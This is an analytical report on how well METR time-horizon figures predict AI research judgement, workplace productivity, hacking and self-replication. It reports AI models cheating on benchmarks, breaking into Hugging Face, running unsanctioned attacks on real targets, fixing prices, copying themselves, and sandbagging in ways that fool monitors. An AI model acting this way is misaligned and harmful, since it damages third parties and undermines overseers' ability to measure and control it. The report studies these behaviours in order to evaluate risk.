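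A more basic problem is that no person attempted either question in six days. The original researchers had months and used far more computing for their training runs, so part of the gap between their papers and the agents' may reflect the agents' smaller budget. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this, because the agents left so much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments rather than the number.

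### A separate ability or a delay

These failures may mean that research judgement is a separate ability that improves slowly, or hardly at all, as time horizons grow. Or research judgement may follow the same trend with a delay. METR's comparison of different kinds of tasks found this pattern for computer use, where horizons were about 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

The first interpretation has a plausible mechanism. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best where software can check success, as in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether it was good. Time horizon tasks also need answers that software can check. Naam argues that automatic grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and Lee notes that in real workplaces it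 is sometimes unclear what needs doing. If developers train models on the kinds of tasks evaluators use, time horizons could keep growing without much improvement in judgement.

The second interpretation can be put in numbers. Suppose horizons on judgement tasks follow the software trend with a delay *L*, and both double every *T* days. Then at any moment

$$\frac{h_{\text{judgement}}}{h_{\text{software}}}=2^{-L/T}$$

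METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, if judgement horizons lagged software horizons by a year, they would be about one-seventh as long. An agent with a software horizon of 16 hours would have a judgement horizon of about 2.3 hours. The ratio would stay the same as both horizons grew, but it would keep falling if judgement were a separate ability that barely improved.

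Two rejected papers are too little evidence to distinguish between these possibilities, because all three make two failures likely. Suppose each research question represents a month of work, or 160 hours. At METR's average slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on a task of that length about 12% of the time. It would therefore fail both 77% of the time even if research judgement were no harder for it than software. If its research judgement lagged a year behind its software ability, it would fail both 95% of the time, and if it had no research judgement, it would always fail.

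How the agents failed is more informative than the rejections. The personas agent abandoned two of its three methods within five hours of starting, so the length of the project is unlikely to explain that failure. The same agents kept complicated experiments running for days. This is reasonable evidence that current models find choosing between research directions harder than engineering of similar length. But it shows the gap at only one point in time, so the ability to choose directions could either lag behind engineering ability or be separate from it.

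Models show some signs of improvement. Opus 4.8 did better in the final runs than in trial runs without extended reasoning, which reviewed the literature poorly and produced much less readable papers. On the speedrun, models went from no gain to a 1.5% gain within a few releases. But the better runs still had the same main failures, and the speedrun gains came largely from adjusting settings, so neither result clearly shows that the models' judgement is improving rather than other parts of their performance.

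Agents are also better at some kinds of engineering than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code to run finished models. If the tasks were about equally long, length would not explain that difference, and time horizons would miss differences in engineering ability as well as in judgement.

AI could speed up research even if its judgement is weak, because people can choose the direction and leave the engineering to agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns this kind of acceleration, which does not require an agent to complete a project alone. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be necessary for it. A developer whose danger threshold is based on the pace of research therefore can't treat two rejected papers as proof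 that its model is below the threshold.

Repeating the same judgement tests on several generations of models would be the clearest way to separate the two interpretations. If judgement lags by one year, the best models of late 2027 should do about as well on judgement tasks as the best models of late 2026 did on equally long tasks that software can check. If judgement scores stay flat while time horizons on software tasks grow sevenfold, a one-year delay is no longer a credible explanation. The tests would need graded scores, because a count of useful evaluation designs could stay at zero for years while the designs steadily improved.

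Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Fable 5's results will be hard to interpret because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, which could explain a low score. The speedrun would be easier to repeat, and according to The Decoder, METR's results do not cover any of the three models. If newer agents only reach 1.5% more cheaply, they are probably finding the same kinds of improvement as before. If they keep making progress at $10,000, and the maintainer finds their ideas useful for other models too, they have begun to overcome the limit in the apple-picking model.

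Models' failures in longer research projects could come from poor judgement or from losing track of instructions and budgets. To distinguish these causes, researchers could take decisions that experts make in an hour, such as which of three experiments to run next, and compare models' success on them with their success on hour-long software tasks. If models did poorly only on the decisions, that would show that the problem is judgement. If they did equally well on both, losing track of instructions and budgets would be the more likely cause.

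Another experiment would have an expert advise the agents at the points where they went wrong. If an hour of advice made a rejected project acceptable, the agents had lacked judgement; otherwise, their problems were more widespread. METR considers experiments that compare people working with and without AI assistance very informative but hard to organise.

If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train models in judgement, much as they now use automatic checks to train them in coding, and the gap could close quickly. The reviewers in the Kirgis study consistently rejected both papers, and for many of the right reasons, but both deserved rejection, so reviewers that reject everything would have looked equally good. Giving the reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would show whether they can tell the difference, without another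 six-day project.

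## Evidence from real use

Time horizons and dangerous capability evaluations rely on tasks that evaluators choose and prepare. Both are meant to warn of what happens outside the tests, such as AI speeding up its own development or breaking into real networks. OpenAI, Google and METR have now published data on how agents perform inside AI companies, and public records of software vulnerabilities provide some evidence on hacking.

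### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI studied the work that its researchers gave to coding agents, counting everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. In the September 2026 data, which cover January to July, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its trend chart omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

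METR's time horizon tests are stricter because nobody helps the agent. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of the intern allows for human direction, so the claim doesn't imply a time horizon of several days.

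In November, OpenAI published a longer series, this time with estimates of how often agents succeed on their own:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

(The last two rows are not OpenAI's. They come from a logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with every task placed at the geometric midpoint of its group, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.)

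The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's recent estimates for its own tasks. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are rough because they are for tasks much shorter than those in either group. But Naam (discussed below) also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. So whether the horizon on real work is keeping up with the benchmark trend may depend on the success rate used.

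The growth could also come partly from changes in the tasks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Such a change could affect the overall success rate because success varies so much with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 72% of technical questions, 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or test models, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

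Suppose a group of tasks contains only monitoring and code for running models. If the share of monitoring rises from 20% to 40%, the success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even if the agents have not improved. In OpenAI's September data, monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew notably between January and August, so such a shift is plausible. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

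METR had a similar problem in an experiment on programmers' productivity. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who declined were probably those who benefited most from AI, so the experiment probably underestimated the benefit. METR decided that the results were unreliable and began to redesign the study. OpenAI's data have no comparison group, and researchers chose which tasks to delegate and how to describe them.

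The classifier adds more uncertainty. If it could not determine the outcome of 20% of tasks and OpenAI reported 46% success on the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar.

High-level planning makes up a very small share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. The success rates therefore mostly measure engineering, analysis and communication, and provide little evidence about the research judgement that agents lacked in controlled tests.

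### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the companies' data contradict the usual picture of AI progress. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google estimate comes from a chart the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart is very similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show whether the horizon is growing.

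Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from models' capability index scores under the five-point rule. The predicted horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. METR did not measure these horizons, but its measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's workplace figure and 21 times Google's. Much of the gap Naam reports may therefore come from extending the index beyond the measured horizons.

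Much of the remaining gap could come from whose times are used to measure the tasks. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code to fix the same issues. If the companies estimated how long an experienced insider would need, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors 1.3 to 4.8 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam acknowledges this problem and estimates that the difference between experts and METR's people is up to tenfold. A tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

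This correction may not apply in full, because OpenAI's September post describes only "the estimated time a human would take". If the estimates are for a skilled person who doesn't know OpenAI's systems, most of the correction is unnecessary. The estimates may also be wrong for other reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons with different assumptions about human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. OpenAI's growth rates may therefore be more trustworthy than its horizons, if its method of estimating human times stayed the same.

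Researchers also give agents vague or impossible tasks, which METR tries to keep out of its suite. If a share *u* of tasks fail regardless of the agent's ability, an agent that would otherwise succeed with probability *p* has an observed success rate of

$$p_{\text{observed}}=(1-u)\,p$$

When *u* is 10%, an agent needs an 89% success rate on the feasible tasks to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, the true 80% horizon is then about 2.8 times the observed one, while the true 50% horizon is only about 1.4 times the observed one. When *u* is above 20%, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

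Naam's figure of 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for such tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, and he reports that his conclusions don't depend on it. He mentions no such adjustment for Google, so Google's shorter horizon may not mean that its agents are worse. Impossible tasks should be removed when testing whether METR's tasks measure an agent's ability correctly, but an estimate of how much work an agent can take over from researchers should include vague tasks, because clarifying them is part of the researchers' work.

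The gap is smaller at 50% success. The implied horizon of 2.2 hours at OpenAI in October is about a fifth of the 11.3 hours that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard scoring rule. If OpenAI's estimates are for insiders, the insiders' speed alone could explain a fivefold difference. But METR doesn't consider its result for Sol robust, and some OpenAI staff were probably using stronger models by October, so the real gap could be larger.

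These data can't show whether models with longer time horizons do better in real research. OpenAI's headline results are success rates by month, not separated by model, and Google's chart covers one period at another company. Correlating benchmark horizons with workplace success would require results for each model on similar tasks. Even then, staff might give the hardest tasks to the strongest model, which would make it look worse than it is.

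### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns the pace of research itself, which is also the subject of a danger threshold for AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held around 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

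METR's main measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's own version of the ECI before and after October 2025. Their scores grew 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the result as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The interval doesn't cover every choice METR made. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways to do the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this last result may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

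The estimate also depends on a few models that outsiders can't test. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the figure could also be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of this time. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result can be consistent with METR's finding about training compute,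 since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

OpenAI's version of the index suggests a much smaller change. iXBT reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The first rate is 1.17 times the second, although this compares OpenAI with the whole frontier rather than with its own earlier growth.

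METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in the speed of progress from 1 to 1.9, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR considers the estimate very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during the year.

METR gives little weight to what staff say about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast, Infobae reports. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, wording and framing. The 12-fold figure could still be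 consistent with a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the total would go about twice as fast.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

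The companies that supply these data have a stake in how people interpret them. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so evidence of fast progress could attract investors, but it could also bring stricter regulation. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publish this kind of data. It isn't obvious which way these interests would bias the numbers, but each company decides what outsiders can see.

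### How short horizons and fast progress can both be true

METR heard from Anthropic's staff that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant to people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. An assistant doesn't need a long time horizon to save a lot of time. Suppose a person needs time *t* for a task and time *c* to describe it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person does the task by hand after each failure, the person spends on average

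$$c+(1-p)\,t$$

If an agent succeeds at a 16-minute task 80% of the time, and instruction and checking take three minutes, delegating the task takes the researcher an average of 6.2 minutes, including redoing the failures. If such tasks make up 80% of a researcher's work and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher gets almost twice as much done. Delegating a longer task can save time even when the agent usually fails. With a 46% success rate on a three-hour task, delegation saves time as long as instruction and checking take less than 83 minutes.

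By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at the same time, and over 10% had run at least 16. Time horizons don't account for this parallel use, because they concern one attempt at one task.

These calculations show only that the findings are compatible. They leave out the harm done by unnoticed mistakes and the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Saving researchers' time also won't double the pace of progress if computing power or good ideas are the limit. OpenAI staff told the company that the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people, although some pre-training staff had developed ideas with an agent.

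A simpler explanation is that the two results describe different companies. Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so its agents might have much longer workplace horizons than the ones Naam calculates. OpenAI's published data show both short horizons and index growth only slightly above Epoch's trend. That combination fits the view that agents must work alone for long periods before they speed up research much, but one company is too few to confirm it.

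The two kinds of evidence also cover different tasks. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, while Naam's horizons include vague ones. If agents are getting better mostly at work that software can check, a capability index would accelerate even if workplace horizons barely grew. Part of the measured acceleration would then be benchmark progress that doesn't carry over to real research.

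Still, METR's findings make it risky to infer from a short workplace horizon, such as an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, that a model is far from a danger threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Cotra, at METR, reads the later assessment as evidence that Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

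### Disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview

For hacking, the best public evidence from real use is the number of vulnerabilities that companies disclose. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, published in a public database each month. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the highest monthly count was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, roughly three and five times the earlier high.

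Later corrections to the database can't explain a rise of this size. When Epoch revised its figures for 2025, the old record rose about 11%, from roughly 440 to roughly 490. Restricting the data to 21 organisations also keeps out low-quality reports from less reliable sources.

Changes in effort are a much more serious problem. After Anthropic's announcement, both Anthropic and OpenAI began programmes to find and fix flaws in important software with their best models. If companies searched five times as much code with tools no better than before, they could find about five times as many vulnerabilities. Epoch AI is almost certain that some of the rise comes from better tools, but accepts that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of it. We can't separate the two effects by timing, because the announcement brought both a stronger model and a reason to spend more.

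Measuring the models' improvement would require comparing how many serious flaws old and new models find in the same code for the same money. Security companies have run tests that come closer to this, and they found that models had improved more modestly at finding vulnerabilities than one might infer from the public counts.

The counts also depend on when people get access to a model and when they publish what they find. Companies often wait until a fix is ready before they disclose a flaw, so July's total may include discoveries from earlier months. Anthropic claims that its programme Project Glasswing alone has identified over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Epoch counted about 4,050 disclosures from all sources in June and July combined, so many of Glasswing's findings probably remain private or fall outside the 21 organisations. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is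 useful, and outsiders can't check flaws that remain secret.

Even a perfect count of disclosures would be weak evidence on whether time horizons predict hacking ability. The surge followed essentially one release, Mythos Preview, which had both a longer time horizon and a higher Cyber-ECI than earlier models. Both measures would have predicted more discoveries, without implying a particular number. Disclosures also reflect how well people and models find flaws, while Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them.

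A real attack in July 2026 is more direct evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. They combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Epoch AI notes that experts' assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The cyber tests were therefore a useful warning in this case. METR's time horizon for Sol was much less informative because it depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating.

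## Tests of autonomy and self-replication

Evaluators use "autonomy" to mean how much an agent can do without human help. They worry most about *autonomous replication and adaptation*. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes this as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control.

People often take the time horizon as a direct measure of autonomy. The agent works alone in METR's tests, and a longer task gives it more chances to get stuck. METR's largest set of tasks has "autonomy" in its name, and AISI treats success on longer tasks as a sign of growing autonomy.

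METR measures time horizons on tasks that someone else has set and that have a clear end. An agent outside human control would have to obtain money and computing power, keep itself running when something breaks, adapt to unfamiliar machines and decide what to do next. Some of this work has no obvious length in human time. Keeping a server running for a month, for example, might take a person an hour a week, or about four hours of work spread over 720 hours. An agent with a four-hour horizon might handle each problem as it came up and still lose track of the job before the month ended.

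Recovery from mistakes also matters more over such periods. An agent that has a 2% chance each day of making a mistake that would end its operation, and that can't recover from any of them, has an even chance of lasting 34 days. If it could recover from half of those mistakes, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 days.

### RepliBench and its components

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests the parts of self-replication separately. It has 20 evaluations, of which AISI tracks 11 over time. These cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and staying there. In some tasks, the agent must buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require.

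The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Time horizons would have predicted a rise of roughly this size. METR's 50% horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or 5.9 doublings. At METR's average slope, that should raise a success rate of 5% to about 65%. But AISI reports the starting rate only as "less than 5%", and if it was 1%, the same calculation would give 26%. AISI also doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether those with longer horizons did better on RepliBench. The data support only the weak prediction that time horizons and RepliBench scores both rise over time.

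A 60% success rate on the components is also very different from a 60% chance of replicating. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four required stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. If its chances were 90% at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. AISI found this sort of unevenness in the best models, which did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy a model onto a machine and keep their access to it.

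AISI's tasks are simplified, and it considers models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. The ability to avoid detection may also improve more slowly than other skills, since GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion challenges.

### Replication from start to finish

More recent tests cover the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, agents had to break into another computer on a test network, copy a model to it and get the copy working. Four of the models also have METR horizons:

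| Model | METR 50% horizon | Replication success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 81% |

(The success rates leave out refusals where the study counts them separately. The first three horizons are METR's January 2026 values.)

The rank correlation is 0.8, but this is weak evidence because two random orderings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six. Only GPT-5 and Opus 4 are in the wrong order, which may be chance, since Opus 4 succeeded twice in 36 attempts and GPT-5 failed all of its roughly 50.

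The horizons are much worse at predicting the size of the differences. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon slightly more than doubled. At METR's average slope, that should have raised the success rate from 16% to about 28%, but it rose to 81%.

The results for each step suggest why. Opus 4.5 broke into the target in all 37 attempts that it didn't refuse. It reached the last step, getting the copied model to respond, in 26 of them, but completed that step in only six. A model that was just as good at the other steps but never failed the last one would have scored 70%. So a large part of the improvement could come from one fairly narrow skill, which would hardly affect a time horizon based on more than 200 tasks.

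GPT-5.4 had different weaknesses. It completed the last step in all 12 runs that reached it, but its overall success rate was only 33% because most of the other runs failed after it had found the model files and before the copy started running. Two models with similar time horizons could easily fail at different steps, so judging which is closer to replicating requires the results for each step.

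The 81% rate overstates how close Opus 4.6 is to copying itself. Opus 4.6 copied Qwen, a family of open models. To copy itself, it would first have to obtain its own weights from Anthropic. The copy is also much weaker than Opus 4.6. Qwen models succeeded in 6% to 33% of their own attempts, depending on the version. If Opus 4.6 made one attempt and its copy made one, the chance of a second copy would be at most about 27%.

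The test network was also easy to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

### Small models on cheap hardware

The most capable model may not be able to spread most easily, because it needs expensive hardware. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic therefore tested whether small models could replicate on cheap internet-connected devices. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests.

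This fits the Palisade results reasonably well. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good on its narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which have horizons of about 12 and 6 hours. Models at that level seem able to replicate in easy environments. Treating this as a threshold in hours would be rash, because the link between horizons and replication relies on AISI's cyber tasks, and the developers of each replication test chose its difficulty.

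Zhou and Freeman projected in October 2026 that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. They expect replication to be slow even then, with the number of copies doubling over days. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the simplified tests left out some security measures, and Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

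METR mostly measures frontier models, so its chart can miss the risk of smaller models spreading uncontrollably. A small model might have a much shorter horizon than the leading one and still be the greater concern, because it could run on far more machines. To track this risk, METR would have to report the longest horizon among models below a given size.

### Learning from experience

Agents can already work on a set task for a long time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy cyber range lasted almost 43 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), although nobody was defending the network. On MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, they work for weeks at a time, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best score of 56%. Both tasks have a fixed goal, but an agent that had to look after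 itself would also need to get better at things it was initially bad at.

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure this. Agents repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and the player can complete up to 21 objectives. Agents may take notes between games, and only their last few games count towards the score.

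Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played no better after as many as 30 games than they did at first. They scored far below an expert, who completed 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started out better. The longest time horizons METR measured grew at least fourfold in the year between these generations, so longer horizons did not come with an ability to learn from practice.

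The agents also tried few strategies. Before each game, the player chooses a deck of cards, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. The research agents in the Kirgis study, which also ran on Opus 4.8, similarly gave up on alternatives early.

Poor learning wasn't the only problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a good strategy as well as finding one. (Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.)

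Results changed quickly after July. Epoch AI now compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without, while other frontier models completed two or three more. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median score of the 13 people who finished Epoch's human trial.

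Astra did this largely by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that collects one researcher's reports, says that Astra used the card to get a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch then banned it to measure whether models learn the game as a whole, which makes sense for a learning benchmark. But the discovery may be a more worrying sign of autonomy than ordinary improvement, because an agent trying to survive would benefit greatly from finding such shortcuts.

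It is hard to know how much of the change since July reflects better models, because Epoch has also changed the instructions, the scoring and how the models' working memory is managed since the first version of the benchmark. Generality Labs, which audited that version, thought it brought out less learning than models were capable of. Epoch did find that more capable models take better notes and learn more. If that continues, horizons and learning scores may start to rise together, and a correlation measured in 2027 could look much stronger than one measured in mid-2026.

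Any test done before release could also miss a dangerous skill that a model learns on the job afterwards, as Epoch points out. A time horizon describes what a model can do when METR tests it, so the longer such a model stays in use, the more its time horizon could underestimate its abilities.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, by the testing company Andon Labs, comes closer to testing an open-ended goal. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with suppliers who may try to cheat it, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the top models make only a small fraction of that.

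Newer models don't always do better. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 earned less than the older Claude Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. Fable 5 set a record on another of the company's benchmarks, so it wasn't simply worse overall. METR had no time horizon for Opus 4.7 that summer, so the two models' horizons can't be compared directly.

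In a competitive version in August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This isn't comparable with the $63,000 estimate, because competitors push prices down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Fable 5 had earlier been the only model in its group to start price-fixing, and it noted in its reasoning that this was collusion. A model's profit therefore reflects what it is willing to do as well as how well it can run a business.

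### Ability and inclination

A long time horizon doesn't show whether a model will act outside its instructions. The chance that an agent does something harmful on its own initiative is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{tries})\times P(\text{succeeds}\mid\text{tries})$$

and horizons are evidence mainly about the second factor. Most replication tests are too, because the evaluators tell the agent to replicate. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025.

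A model's ability to attack and its inclination to do so are hard to separate in a single score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports whether models given a cyber evaluation attacked targets outside it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If Astra and Sol had both tried in 30% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, they would have got about the same scores with no difference in inclination. AISI reports that Astra also engaged in other unsanctioned activity more often, so it probably was more inclined to attack. But the size of the difference is uncertain, and the models may have behaved differently because they noticed that the environment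 was simulated.

Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI later studied why Claude Mythos 5 had done this. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often when AISI made clear that the target was a real person, even though it agreed that an attack would be harmful. It also justified its actions with biased reasoning more often than Anthropic's less capable models did.

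These results might suggest that more capable models are generally more inclined to misbehave. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found such a pattern when it tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves could help with their work. Small Llama and Qwen models made no copies, while the largest ones did so in 80% and 100% of runs. However, the two large models differed in restraint despite their similar ability to replicate. The Llama model made more than three copies in 40% of runs, and the Qwen model did so in all of them.

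The rates in the Palisade study imply that GPT-5 refused in about 6% of its replication attempts, GPT-5.1 in about a third and GPT-5.4 in more than half. OpenAI's models thus became less willing to hack when told to, but later ones also became more likely to attack targets they had not been asked to attack. Developers can train a model to refuse an obviously harmful request without making it stay within the limits of a legitimate task, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that an agent will follow its instructions.

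A model's inclinations can also distort measurements of its ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating did with its time horizon. A model might do badly on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. AISI found that models can do this when prompted, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests and found no unprompted reasoning about underperforming, but its monitors would miss a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

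## One horizon figure as a proxy for several risks

A developer could decide on safeguards by treating every model with a time horizon above some cutoff, such as 12 hours, as dangerous. The most serious mistake would be to miss models that cross a danger threshold while their horizons are below the cutoff. A measure can predict danger scores well on average and still miss many of these models.

Suppose a developer uses a time-horizon threshold to identify dangerous models, and it classifies 38 of 40 models correctly, an accuracy of 95%. If only four models are dangerous and both errors are dangerous models below the threshold, the threshold misses half of the dangerous models.

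### How low to set the mark

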